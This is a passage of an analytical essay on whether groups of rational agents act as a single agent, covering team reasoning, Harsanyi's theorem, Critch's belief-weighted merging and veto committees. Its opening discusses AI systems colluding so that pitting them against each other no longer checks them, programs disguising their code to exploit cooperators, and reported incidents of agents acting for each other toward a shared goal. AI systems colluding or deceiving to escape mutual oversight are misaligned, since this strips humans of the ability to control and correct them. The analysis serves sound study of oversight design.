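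### Yudkowsky's claim about intelligent agents

Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent agents would probably overcome these difficulties. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of his 2022 essay, lists reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. One is that once AI systems can reason about each other's code, or about what that code probably is, people won't be able to keep them in check by setting them against each other, as Drexler hoped to do. He concludes, "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent".

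This doesn't contradict Drexler's claim, since agents that *can* behave as a single agent need not do so. But someone relying on two AI systems to check each other would want to know how likely they are to cooperate.

The work on programs partly supports Yudkowsky. It shows that agents with different code can reach CC in a single play with nobody to enforce an agreement, so the dilemma's payoffs do not guarantee that agents won't collude. Duclaux and colleagues also found in their prisoner's dilemma experiments that greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread.

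The theorems don't establish the "probably", however, because most of them assume that each program can read the other's code, whereas Yudkowsky allows for agents that have only probabilities to go on. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot for that situation, which cooperates if it calculates a high enough probability that the other program is one that would cooperate with it. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited by a program that only appears cooperative, and an agent clever enough to analyse another's code might also be able to disguise its own.

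Duclaux and colleagues also mention reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looked individually irrational. But the reports describe the agents as working towards a shared goal. If they did share one, ending a run for it could have been in each agent's interest, and they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma.

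Yudkowsky could answer that superintelligent agents would find ways to verify each other, since they would all gain from it. That may be true, but they would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Player 1 prefers the equilibrium with payoffs of 4 and 1.5 to the one with payoffs of 3 and 3, and player 2 prefers the reverse. Neither equilibrium Pareto-dominates the other, so the players could hold out for different ones however intelligent they are.

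## Team reasoning and the choice of who is the agent

So far, each player has asked "What should I do?" Some economists and philosophers think people can also ask "What should we do?", work out which combination of acts would be best for the group, and do their part in it. They call this team reasoning. Two players who reason this way in the prisoner's dilemma would compare the four outcomes, settle on CC and cooperate, even without a contract or any prospect of meeting again.

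The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the fullest versions of the theory. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) set out team reasoning as an explicit pattern of inference. Suppose both players think of the pair as a single unit with a single objective, and one combination of acts serves that objective best. If all this is common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on, then each can conclude, "I should do my part in that combination." If the group has only one member, the same pattern yields ordinary individual choice.

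### A game with an obvious answer

The best case for the theory is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ.

Gold and Sugden report that the overwhelming majority of people choose high in experiments, but standard game theory has difficulty explaining why they should. Player 1 should choose whatever they expect player 2 to choose, but what they should expect depends on what player 2 expects them to do, so the reasoning is circular. Player 1 might treat player 2's choices as equally likely, in which case high is worth 1 on average and low is worth 0.5. Gold and Sugden accept that inference but point out that player 2's rationality does not imply that the probability is one half.

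Team reasoners don't have this problem, because they compare combinations of acts and both choosing high is the best one.

### Caring about the pair is not enough

Bacharach thought team reasoning differed from altruism. In *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, Petersson (2016) explains Bacharach's distinction between a "team benefactor", who wants what is best for the group but still asks what she herself should do, and a "team reasoner", who asks what the group should do.

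The distinction makes no difference with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If both players want to maximise the sum of their payoffs, both cooperate, because cooperating raises the sum from 5 to 6 when the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 when the other defects.

Now suppose that a lone defector gets 4, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone cooperator gets −2. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better for each player whatever the other does and both prefer CC to DD. But the totals are now:

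| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 6 | 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2 | 4 |

A benefactor who expects the other player to defect should defect too, since cooperating would lower the total from 4 to 2. The two benefactors are playing a version of Hi-Lo in which mutual defection (DD) is one of the equilibria, but team reasoners would choose mutual cooperation (CC).

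Even two people with the same utility function can fail to maximise it together, because a shared goal doesn't guarantee that they will choose the right combination of acts. People who treat a group as one agent often wrongly assume that conflicting goals are the only obstacle.

### When the other player may not be on the team

Bacharach did not think that everyone in a prisoner's dilemma would reason as a team. He compared the game to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. A player who notices that both do better at CC than at DD may see a problem "for us", while one who notices the chance of being double-crossed may see a problem "for me". Bacharach called these ways of seeing the problem "frames".

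In his model, each player independently thinks of the "we" frame with probability *w*, and otherwise defects. Players who think of it know *w* and look for the best set of instructions for whoever is on the team, allowing for the chance that the other player isn't.

Suppose the team wants to maximise the total payoff, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If its instruction is to cooperate, both players cooperate with probability *w*², exactly one does with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and neither does with probability (1 − *w*)². The expected total is therefore

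6*w*² + 5 × 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 2(1 − *w*)² = 2 + 6*w* − 2*w*²

If the team tells both players to defect, the total is 2. If it tells one to cooperate and the other to defect, the expected total is 2 + 3*w*. Telling both to cooperate is the best of these options whenever *w* is above zero.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −2, telling both to cooperate gives an expected total of

6*w*² + 2 × 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 4(1 − *w*)² = 4 − 4*w* + 6*w*²

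Telling both to defect gives 4, so telling both to cooperate is better only if 6*w*² is more than 4*w*, that is, if *w* is above two thirds. Telling only one player to cooperate gives 4 − 2*w*, which is worse than 4.

| Probability *w* that a player thinks as "we" | Expected total from "cooperate", payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Expected total from "cooperate", payoffs 4, 3, 2, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.12 | 3.44 |
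| 0.5 | 4.50 | 3.50 |
| 2/3 | 5.11 | 4.00 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 4.64 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| **Total if both defect** | **2.00** | **4.00** |

The two games differ because a player who cooperates while the other defects raises the total payoff from 2 to 5 in the first game but lowers it from 4 to 2 in the second. Cooperation therefore poses no risk to the team's total in the first game.

However, the individual team member can lose a great deal. In the first game with *w* at 0.2, a team reasoner cooperates and averages only 0.6. She would have averaged 1.8 by defecting, and would have got 1 if both players had defected.

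Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, explains that Sugden objects to this feature of Bacharach's theory. Sugden sees the point of team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, so it should not leave anyone worse off. His team reasoners do their part only if they have reason to believe that the other members identify with the group and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. Members could get this assurance from a public promise, or from long experience of a practice such as giving directions to strangers.

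Bacharach and Sugden also disagree about what a team can aim at. Bacharach expected teams to respect unanimous preferences and to care about fairness, but he treated this as a hypothesis to test. He thought identifying with a group could explain why members of nationalist movements are willing to die for the cause. Sugden requires the team's objective to benefit every member.

Sugden's requirement also avoids the problem of comparing the players' utilities in the dilemma. CC is the only outcome that both players prefer to DD, so a team seeking mutual advantage would choose it whatever units we used. A team that maximises the sum of utilities has to settle on units first, and with some units player 2's "part" would be to cooperate while player 1 defects.

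### Hurley's argument about the unit of agency

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the idea of rationality does not require the agent to be an individual. Instrumental rationality means choosing the best means to one's ends. Applying it requires a set of options and a way of judging their consequences, but the options could be the combined acts of two people as easily as the acts of one. Standard game theory adds an assumption that, in Hurley's words (quoted by Petersson), "holds the unit of activity exogenously fixed at the individual".

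Hurley argues in *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* (2003) that this assumption is hard to justify. The same person can belong to several overlapping units, which raises the question of which one should act. According to Gold and Sugden, her answer in earlier work was that people should survey the units possible in the circumstances, ask which would be best, and contribute to that one.

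Her negative point seems right. The mathematics of maximising doesn't restrict who the maximiser can be, and game theorists routinely treat a firm or a country as a single player.

Her advice about choosing a unit is harder to apply to our two players. Gold and Sugden explain that it relies on agent-neutral goals, which ought to be pursued but don't belong to anyone in particular. Our players may not have such a goal. If each cares only about their own payoff, each would prefer that the other join the team while they stay out and defect. They therefore can't agree on the best unit until they agree on the goal it should serve.

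Bacharach avoids this difficulty by denying that people choose the unit of agency. On his account, a psychological process brings the "we" frame to mind, and reasoning begins only after that. This makes his theory easier to defend, but it also gives him no grounds for saying that someone who sees the dilemma as a problem "for me" has made a mistake.

### Has the game changed?

Binmore thinks that a player who cooperates was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Gold and Sugden quote him dismissing the idea that cooperating in one could be rational as "a wrong analysis of the wrong game".

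Petersson makes a similar objection without rejecting team reasoning. If we treat the pair as one agent who can choose any of the four outcomes, that agent doesn't face a prisoner's dilemma. It picks the outcome it likes best, and no game theorist would disagree. Petersson concludes that team reasoning transforms the situation, as a promise backed by penalties would, rather than solving the original problem.

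Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs show what each player wants to achieve *as an individual agent*. They agree with Binmore that players who see themselves as individuals should defect. But players who see themselves as a team need different payoffs, which describe what the team wants. On this view, Binmore has assumed, rather than shown, that the individual is the agent.

I think Petersson is right that team reasoning doesn't refute the case for defecting, but it does change the situation. A contract alters the consequences of each player's act, and altruism alters the players' preferences. Team reasoning can leave both as they were and change only how each player decides. It is in effect another composition rule, but one that exists only in the players' minds.

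When both players reason as a team with the same objective, and both know it, the pair can maximise a Pareto-respecting function. But Drexler claimed only that two utility-maximising agents "need not" form a utility-maximising group, so to refute him a critic would have to show that rational players must reason as a team.

The psychologists Barclay and Daly (2003) object more bluntly that decision theory has to be about individuals because "individuals make decisions, not groups". But individuals make the decisions in team reasoning too, since each person separately reaches a conclusion about what *I* should do. Team reasoning therefore requires much less than the group agents List and Pettit describe, which have beliefs and goals of their own.

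### Why join the team?

Even if team reasoning is coherent, an individual may wonder why she should adopt it. Browne's *Why Should We Team Reason?* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2018) argues that Hurley did not answer this question. Individuals often do better by reasoning for themselves, and the conditions that would make team reasoning rational for a member of a team also make joining the team unnecessary.

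In Hi-Lo, player 1 can safely reason as a team member if she has good reason to expect player 2 to choose high. But then choosing high is also best for her as an individual, so she gains nothing by reasoning as a team member. If she has no such reason, she may choose high and get nothing.

A defender could answer that player 1's expectation needs some basis. Perhaps she expects player 2 to choose high because she thinks player 2 is a team reasoner. Player 2's team reasoning then helps explain the outcome, even if player 1's doesn't.

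In the prisoner's dilemma, the problem is worse. If player 1 is sure that player 2 will cooperate, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so assurance about player 2 makes it more tempting to leave the team. We could give her a reason to stay by fining defectors 3 units, but then she would cooperate without any team reasoning.

There may be an exception when people can recognise team reasoners. A player might then gain by becoming one, just as she might by becoming one of Gauthier's constrained maximisers, so joining would not be redundant. A critic could still say that the benefit comes from being predictably cooperative, and that team reasoning is only one way to be so.

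Gold herself now doubts that rationality can give people a reason to join a group. In *Team reasoning and the rational choice of payoff-dominant outcomes in games* (2018), she and the psychologist Andrew Colman argue that team reasoning is rational for someone who already identifies with a group. However, they find "probably insuperable" problems with attempts to show that rationality requires people to identify with one. They think morality is a more promising basis for the requirement.

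This conclusion seems right to me for players whose payoffs already describe everything they want as individuals. Each could be right that the pair would do better if both thought as a team, and still have no reason of her own to be the first to do so.

### What people do in one-shot games

Gold and Sugden, citing Sally (1995), report that between 40 and 50 per cent of people typically cooperate when they play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money. Bacharach explains this by proposing that the "we" frame comes to mind for some players and not others.

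If he is right, many pairs will still fail to act as a single agent. If 45 per cent of players cooperate and we pair players at random, both will cooperate (CC) in about 20 per cent of pairs, only one will cooperate in about 50 per cent, and both will defect (DD) in about 30 per cent.

The experiment by Charness and colleagues, in which more people cooperated when mutual cooperation paid more, lets us look at the theory more closely if we add up what each pair earned. Two defectors always earned $4 between them, and the other totals were:

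| Each player's reward for mutual cooperation | Total for two cooperators | Total for one cooperator and one defector | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $6 | $8 | 23% |
| $4 | $8 | $8 | 34% |
| $5 | $10 | $8 | 51% |
| $6 | $12 | $8 | 60% |

More than half of the participants cooperated only in the versions where mutual cooperation gave the pair the highest total. This fits Bacharach's idea that people are more likely to think as "we" when they notice a strong common interest. It also fits the simpler idea that people care somewhat about each other's earnings, since cooperating does more for the other player when the reward is higher.

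Bacharach's model also fits these results too easily. At the rates of cooperation in the experiment, a team maximising its total earnings would tell its members to cooperate in all four versions. The share of people who cooperate would then be *w*, which the model doesn't specify in advance.

The game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −2 would be a stricter test. If teams maximise the total and their members know *w*, nobody should cooperate unless *w* is above two thirds. We should therefore see either no cooperation or more than two thirds of players cooperating. If 40 per cent cooperated, at least one of the model's assumptions would be wrong.

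Colman and his colleagues Briony Pulford and Jo Rose tested team reasoning directly. They assumed that teams aim for outcomes that Pareto-dominate a Nash equilibrium. But Gold notes that these outcomes also had the highest total payoff in the games they used, so the experiment could not show whether teams were aiming for Pareto dominance or for the highest total.

### Parfit on theories that defeat themselves

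Derek Parfit described the conflict between "I" and "we" differently in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they are certain to cause the aims it gives each of them to be worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. The theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself is self-defeating in this way in the prisoner's dilemma, because the players get 1 each if both follow it and 3 each if neither does.

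Parfit did not think this refuted the self-interest theory. *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (2010) notes, quoting him, that the theory is about what *each of us* has most reason to do. A player who follows it by defecting gets more than he would have got by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so each player succeeds by the theory's own standard. The theory fails only as advice to both players together, which a theory of individual rationality doesn't claim to offer.

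Parfit's defence shows that the self-interest theory is consistent, but it assumes that the individual is the one who needs advice. Hurley could accept the defence and still ask why there shouldn't also be a theory of what *we* have most reason to do.

Parfit held morality to a higher standard because he thought of it as a code for everyone. According to Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, Parfit argued that no plausible moral theory could be directly collectively self-defeating. Budolfson disagrees, as his title shows. Parfit's standard would count against a morality that required each of the two saints to put her own city's children first, since the children of both cities would end up with less.

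Almeida (1999), in *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing*, shows that giving everyone the same goal, such as maximising the total, solves simple two-person dilemmas but not many larger ones. In one of his examples, three players get 5 each if all cooperate and 4 each if all defect. The third player is selfish and always does better by defecting. Once that player defects, the other two get 3 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one of the two cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 5.

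Two selfish players would both defect and get 4 each. Two players who give equal weight to each other's interests could end up with 3 each, although both would prefer 4. If each expects the other to cooperate, each will cooperate too, because that gives the two of them a total of 6 instead of 5. Team reasoners who know that the third player will defect would compare the combinations available to the two of them, and both would defect.

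## Cooperating groups that still lack a single utility function

Two players who sign a contract, reason as a team or read each other's programs can reach CC, but this does not necessarily make them a single maximiser. A group can avoid every Pareto-dominated outcome and still have no utility function that accounts for its choices. This can happen because the group wants to treat its members fairly, because they disagree about the facts, or because each of them can veto a change.

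### Two people and a cake

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave an example in 2025. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each values every extra slice as much as the last. They want to merge into one agent that acts for both. By Harsanyi's theorem, if this agent maximises expected utility and respects their shared preferences, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

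If one person's cake counts for more than the other's in that sum, the agent gives that person every cake. If Alice's and Bob's count equally, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake. It might split a cake evenly, but it would give Alice everything if that produced one extra crumb.

Ngo finds all of these unsatisfactory. The obvious remedy is to toss a fair coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results. Suppose the cake is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the group gives Alice's utility a weight of *a* and Bob's a weight of 1 − *a*. Giving the cake to Alice is then worth *a*, giving it to Bob is worth 1 − *a*, and the toss is worth 0.5, halfway between them.

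### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The economist Peter Diamond had already raised this problem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper of almost the same name. He objected that a society might reasonably prefer tossing a fair coin to decide which of two people gets a prize to simply giving it to either of them.

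A society that prefers the toss violates the independence axiom. The toss gives Alice and Bob each a half chance of getting the cake. We can describe giving the cake to Alice as two half chances that she gets it, so it differs from the toss only in who gets the cake in the second half. If the society is indifferent between Alice having the cake and Bob having it, independence requires it to be indifferent between the toss and giving the cake to Alice.

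A pair that prefers the toss could still be maximising the *product* of its members' expected utilities, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the toss and zero if either person gets the cake for certain. This product rises whenever both members' expected utilities rise, so the pair prefers any option that both members prefer. But the product isn't the expected value of any function on outcomes, so the pair isn't an expected-utility maximiser.

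Valuing the toss creates a problem once the coin has landed. If Alice wins, the pair can either let her have the cake or toss again, and by its own ranking another toss is better. To avoid tossing forever, it has to remember that it has already held a fair toss and stick to the result. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thinks rational agents should be able to lock in a value like fairness by prior agreement, and he rejects the independence axiom for this reason.

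Harsanyi replied to Diamond that a society must be at least as rational as its members, so it has to satisfy independence too. This seems to assume what is in dispute, that the standards for one person's gambles also apply to a group dividing things between people. Counting "losing after a fair chance" as a separate outcome doesn't help, because Alice and Bob, like the players offered a contract, don't care about the procedure.

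### The case for a weighted sum

Commenters on Ngo's example defended the weighted sum, and they had two good arguments.

One commenter thought Ngo hadn't taken Alice's preferences literally enough. If she values every cake equally, she will trade all the cake in half of the possible situations for slightly more than twice as much in the other half. An agent that is indifferent about who gets the cake can arrange this by sending it to whoever is easier to supply.

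Suppose the agent can use its budget to buy either two cakes for the person who is easier to supply or one cake for the other. Each person is equally likely to be the easier one to supply.

| | If Alice is easier to supply | If Bob is easier to supply | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Split the money equally** | Alice 1, Bob 0.5 | Alice 0.5, Bob 1 | 0.75 |
| **Spend it all on whoever is easier to supply** | Alice 2, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 2 | 1 |

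Tossing a coin for the money would also average only 0.75 each. Both people therefore do best with the agent that seemed so unfair.

Someone who hates ending up with nothing probably doesn't value every slice equally. If later slices are worth less, maximising a weighted sum of utilities does divide the cake. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their share, equal weights give each of them half, and a weight of 0.6 for Alice gives her about 69 per cent.

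Another commenter argued more generally that two AI systems deciding how to merge would want their expected utilities to lie on the Pareto frontier, since otherwise another merger would be better for both. Every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, as the supporting lines in the earlier diagram showed. Where the frontier is curved, each point has its own weights and the merger produces a maximiser, but where it is straight, as it is for a single cake, the systems may have to toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become. The commenter expected most realistic frontiers to be curved.

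### Lying, reneging and outsiders

Ngo accepted these points but said that the approach fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob could each gain by lying about how hard they are to supply. If Bob discovers that Alice will always be easier to supply, he has a strong incentive to leave. Outsiders can also exploit the arrangement. If a friend of Alice's offers the pair cheap cakes on condition that Alice eats them, the agent will spend Bob's money to feed Alice.

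He therefore thinks members who can't guarantee each other's honesty would prefer an incentive-compatible procedure, one that each of them does best by following. In the best-known example, Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece. Alice cuts it evenly because Bob will take the larger piece if she doesn't. Nobody has to report their preferences or decide how much Alice's interests count relative to Bob's. Members might also vote, take charge of different kinds of decision, or choose someone to decide for them.

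This is the starting point of what Ngo calls coalitional agency, a theory he admits is still vague, on which agents consist of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. A procedure like cut-and-choose also has no obvious beliefs or goals, so it is harder to predict than a maximiser. Ngo hopes that more elaborate procedures, using prediction markets for beliefs and voting for values, would restore something like beliefs and goals.

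A defender of the weighted sum could reply that members can also choose their procedure efficiently. If they share the same beliefs when they choose, and can randomise between procedures, the best procedure open to them does seem to maximise some weighted sum of their expected utilities. This makes the pair a maximiser when it chooses its rules, but its later decisions under those rules need not maximise the same sum. For example, Alice and Bob might choose cut-and-choose because it is hard to cheat, and then turn down the extra crumb.

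### When members disagree about the facts

So far, Alice and Bob have agreed about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that economists speak of "risk" when the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and of "uncertainty" when people must judge them for themselves, as in betting on horses. Harsanyi's theorem is about risk, and it doesn't extend well to uncertainty.

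Suppose Alice thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1. They agree that Alice will get a cake if it rains and Bob will get it if it doesn't. Each expects to get the cake with probability 0.9, so both prefer this bet to a fair coin toss for it.

No agent with a single probability for rain and fixed weights would make the bet its unique first choice. If the agent thinks the probability of rain is *p*, the bet is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). This is a weighted average of *a*, the value of giving the cake to Alice, and 1 − *a*, the value of giving it to Bob, so the bet can't be better than both. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent between this bet and the reverse one, where Bob gets the cake if it rains. Yet Alice and Bob each think the reverse bet gives them only a one-in-ten chance of getting the cake.

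Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the cake can also go to nobody, and that everyone agrees about the odds on a spinner.

1. Alice is indifferent between getting the cake if it rains and getting it if the spinner lands in a zone that covers 90 per cent of the dial. Bob gets nothing either way, so he is indifferent too.
2. The joint agent must therefore be indifferent. If it gives any weight to Alice's cake, it must think the probability of rain is 0.9.
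3. Bob is indifferent between getting the cake if it rains and getting it if the spinner lands in a zone that covers 10 per cent. Alice gets nothing either way.
4. So if the agent gives any weight to Bob's cake, it must think the probability of rain is 0.1.

It can't think both, so it has to ignore either Alice or Bob.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that this is a general problem for two expected-utility maximisers who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. Typically, an expected-utility maximiser can respect the preferences they share only by having exactly the same preferences as one of them. Their *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* shows that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive even if an outcome's utility can depend on the state of the world, as long as those utilities are identifiable.

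Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a similar result in the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, where an agent's probabilities are derived from its preferences. If the group must strictly prefer whatever all its members strictly prefer, only dictatorial rules work. Under Strong Pareto, which gives every member some weight, no rule works. Both results need technical restrictions, and compromises may exist without them. The spinner argument lets the cake go to nobody because, if somebody always got it, Alice's gain would always be Bob's loss, and their utilities would be too closely related to satisfy these restrictions.

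### Agreement for different reasons

Mongin notes that some writers responded to such results by giving up the Pareto condition, and others by no longer requiring the group to be an expected-utility maximiser. He doubted the Pareto condition himself, arguing in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2017) that a shared preference shouldn't bind a group if its members hold it for different reasons. For example, Alice and Bob agree to bet on the weather only because they disagree about the weather, and at least one of them must be badly wrong.

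*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) weakens the Pareto condition so that it doesn't cover these cases. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had already done this, roughly by applying the condition only when members agree about the relevant probabilities. The group can then have a utility function and a set of beliefs, each a weighted combination of its members'. If Alice's and Bob's beliefs count equally, their agent thinks the probability of rain is 0.5 and regards their bet as no better than a coin toss.

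Whether this is a good answer depends on who is choosing. A government deciding for citizens might sensibly refuse to base a policy on their opposite mistakes. But if Alice and Bob are designing an agent for themselves, both would reject one that refused the bet. Mongin and Pivato describe this as a conflict between judging prospects before and after people learn the facts. Both think the bet is excellent before the weather is known, but afterwards one has a cake and the other has nothing, just as after a toss.

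### Weights that follow the better predictor

If Alice and Bob do want to bet, their agent should give more weight to whichever of them has predicted events better. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a paper about machines with more than one owner, Critch (2017) showed that a joint policy must do this to be Pareto-optimal when each member judges it by their own beliefs.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with another cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. They own a robot that will see the cake and then divide it.

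| Alice's share of the weight | What the robot does | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Changes with the colour | Gives it to Alice if red, Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

If the share is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot faces a tie, which it could break by looking at the colour, but that still wouldn't get both owners to 27. At 1/3, for example, the robot is choosing between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice can't expect more than 20.

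To find the efficient policy, we give each member a starting weight *w* and multiply it by the probability *P* that the member assigned to what the robot has seen so far. The robot then picks the act that maximises

*w*₁*P*₁(observations) × E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂*P*₂(observations) × E₂[*U*₂]

where E₁ and E₂ are each member's own expectations given those observations. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine tenths of the total weight, which is more than two thirds, so she gets the cake.

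Smaller disagreements have smaller effects. Suppose Alice thinks it will rain with probability 0.6 on each of the next two days, Bob thinks the probability is 0.4, and both treat the days as independent. After one wet day, Alice has only 60 per cent of the weight, and the robot would still split the cake. After two, she has 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent, and gets all of it. Bob would get all of it after two dry days. If the robot waits for both days and splits the cake when the weather is mixed, each member expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, slightly more than the 20 each would get if the robot always split it.

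When members have the same beliefs, their weights are always multiplied by the same number, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The argument that efficient mergers produce ordinary maximisers therefore holds only if members share beliefs and bargain honestly.

The efficient, shifting policy behaves exactly as a single maximiser would if it believed in a hidden coin that settles two things at once. If the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice thinks and her utility function is the right one to maximise. If it lands tails, the same is true of Bob. But Critch calls this hidden variable a fiction, and neither Alice nor Bob believes in it. If we describe outcomes by who gets the cake, the pair prefers giving it to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, even though neither cares about the colour.

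The result also has practical limits. Critch assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice learned that Bob was almost certain of the opposite, she might wonder what he knew and trade some of her weight to find out. Members could also lie about their beliefs to get a better deal. And once the robot sees a red cake, Bob has lost the bet and has a reason to take back his half of the robot.

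### A committee with vetoes

A group may also leave some options unranked, even when its members have the same beliefs and reach only outcomes they all accept. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth concluded that the world's financial markets might not have a utility function, because a market works like a committee in which every member has a veto.

His later example is about John and David, who are sharing a pizza.

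| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **John's utility** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **David's utility** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their current pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni. No series of swaps can return them to a pizza they gave up, because every swap they accept makes both of them better off.

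Their preferences as a group are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options the group neither prefers one nor regards the two as equally good. We can't treat each veto as indifference, because mushroom would then have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would therefore have equal utility, even though both agents prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

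The players of the prisoner's dilemma could form a committee like this if every move between outcomes needed both their votes. They would agree to move from DD to CC, so they wouldn't get stuck in mutual defection. Player 2, who already gets 5 at CD, would veto any move out of it, and player 1 would veto any move into it. If these vetoes meant indifference, the committee would have to value CD the same as both CC and DD, but it prefers CC to DD. The pair therefore has no utility function on the four outcomes, even though it has solved the dilemma.

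### Would the committee sign a contract?

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and a co-author credit a colleague, Nate, with the argument that such a committee would do better to become a maximiser. John could agree not to veto moves from mushroom to anchovy if David agreed not to veto moves from anchovy to pepperoni. Each would sometimes give up a veto he wanted to use, but overall they would eat less mushroom and more pepperoni, which both prefer. They would then rank all five toppings: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

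Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and get a single offer of anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and get a single offer of pepperoni. Without the contract they refuse both offers, so John averages 1.5 and David averages 2. With the contract, John averages 2 and David averages 2.5.

David might lose from the contract if the second kind of offer were more common. If he and John start with anchovy three quarters of the time, David averages 2.5 without the contract and 2.25 with it. Wentworth and his co-author would fix this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with a probability of one third, they eat anchovy as often as without the contract, but pepperoni replaces all the mushroom. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5, and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

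They argue that members can always gain in this way when one option is preferred to another and a third is unranked against both. A committee would therefore keep signing contracts until no such gaps were left, and its preferences would then fit a utility function. In a market, an outsider could earn a fee by arranging the contracts. They also think this is a problem for a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hoped to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that people could shut down.

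### Objections to the contract argument

*Why Not Subagents?* lists several weaknesses in its own argument. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but, oddly, consider only the next pizza when they vote. If they planned ahead throughout, they might accept a pizza they disliked to swap it later, and its value to them would change as time ran out. The contract would then have to be a policy for changing circumstances instead of a fixed ranking. They also need to agree on how often each offer will come. If they don't, they may be unable to settle on a probability of giving up a veto. They could add side bets to the contract, but given Critch's result, we shouldn't expect such a contract to produce fixed weights.

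A further objection is that a committee can avoid waste without completing its preferences. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza, and they know that one stall will swap mushroom for anchovy and the next will swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they vote on each swap separately, John vetoes the first and they keep the mushroom pizza. If they vote on whole plans, both approve the two swaps, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But David would veto pepperoni if they had started with anchovy, so the committee's preferences are still incomplete. The critic who raised this objection concluded that Wentworth had shown only that short-sighted committees with incomplete preferences do badly.

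Wentworth suspected that such counterexamples work only when there are very few opportunities to trade. The critic answered that his results hold for decision problems of any size if the agent uses the right rule for choosing between plans.

Much of this disagreement seems to be about how much the committee settles in advance. If John and David have the same beliefs and vote once on a single plan covering every situation they could face, an efficient plan will maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. In that case Wentworth's later view is right, even if they never agree about anchovy. If they vote on plans only as situations come up, they can avoid the waste they foresee and leave other comparisons open. Ngo thinks real bargainers can't list every situation in advance, so they have to vote as situations come up and bargain over how to make decisions.

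## Formal tests of whether a group is one agent

A committee with vetoes is more unified than two prisoners in separate cells, but less so than a single maximiser. To decide whether such a group counts as one agent, we need a definition of "agent" that applies to both groups and their members. Researchers have proposed several, and two prisoners who both defect meet some of them.

### The same kind of object at every level

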